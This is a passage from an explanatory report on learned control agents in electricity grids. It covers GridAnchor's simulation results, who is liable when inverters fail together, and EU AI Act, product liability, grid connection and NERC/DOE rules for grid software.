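In simulations of a rural feeder, a mistaken unit in one dispatch message pushed the highest voltage to 1.067 p.u., above the limit of 1.05. With GridAnchor, the highest voltage at the same step was 1.043 p.u. On the test days, no voltage readings were out of range with GridAnchor, compared with 0.07% without protection. GridAnchor curtailed 8.9% more energy than an expert controller that knew the true state of the feeder.

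The message check may add little to that result. Simpler detectors did nearly as well when Bahi and Masrur paired them with the same repair step. Of the 257 errors they planted in the forecasts and voltage estimates, only 3 led to an unsafe action, and most unsafe actions began with the dispatch agent. On this feeder, checking the final action seems to matter more than checking the messages before it. GridAnchor also missed most messages that were out of date but consistent with one another. It can only examine agents that send messages, so it would not detect two inverters that interact through the voltage.

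### Who answers for a failure

Even when engineers can trace an error to one agent, somebody has to pay for the damage, and a group failure may have no single faulty agent. Suppose two neighbours buy inverters from different manufacturers, and together the inverters make the voltage oscillate, which destroys a third neighbour's heat pump. Each manufacturer can show that its inverter is stable alone, each owner has followed the instructions, and the network operator approved each connection separately.

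One way to assign responsibility is for the operator to give every inverter a maximum gain. An owner or manufacturer then answers for exceeding it, and the operator answers if the permitted gains are unsafe together. This works only if each device records its software version, measurements and actions, because otherwise nobody can show which limit failed. It also requires a safety condition that can be split into a limit for each device, as with the slope limits for voltage. A shared neural-network critic provides no comparable limits to inspect.

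The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. When courts judge whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. Companies liable for the same damage can be jointly liable. Only private individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so a factory that loses production would need a contract or national law to recover its losses.

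### Rules for grid software

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components in the supply of electricity. It defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. For critical infrastructure, the Act's preamble describes safety components more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure but are not needed for it to function. A learned safety filter would probably fit both descriptions, but a dispatch agent may fit only the first, so the agent's status is less certain.

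The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have risk management, logs, technical documentation and people who can oversee and stop them. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment the European Commission proposed in November 2025 would delay them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Nobody can approve each action of an inverter that responds in a fraction of a second, so human oversight would have to consist of monitoring, a way to disconnect the agent and a tested fallback.

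Connection standards limit how a learned agent can control an inverter. Under EU rules, new generators must reduce output gradually at high frequency, following a straight line that starts at a threshold between 50.2 and 50.5 hertz, with a droop between 2% and 12%. A freely learned curve would not comply in that frequency range, even if it were proven stable. The voltage curves in IEEE 1547 have adjustable settings. A learned agent could comply most easily by choosing those settings within the permitted ranges, which leaves the inverter's certified behaviour intact.

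In North America, NERC published a white paper on AI in real-time system operations in 2024. NERC's binding standards apply to organisations and require transmission operators to staff their control rooms with certified people. A utility that lets an agent choose an action therefore remains responsible for the result.

In 2024, the US Department of Energy divided the risks of AI in energy infrastructure into four groups: unintended failures, attacks on AI systems, hostile uses of AI, and compromised software suppliers. Failures of learned control belong to the first group, though the department's current projects mainly concern planning, security and help for operators. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the department's Genesis Mission funds tools to manage grid operations, speed up connection studies and support operators in real time. One grant went to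 a project led by Arizona State University for a scenario-planning tool, according to ASU News' *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research* (2026). Department officials told Federal News Network (2026) that AI is helping them find weak points in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another.
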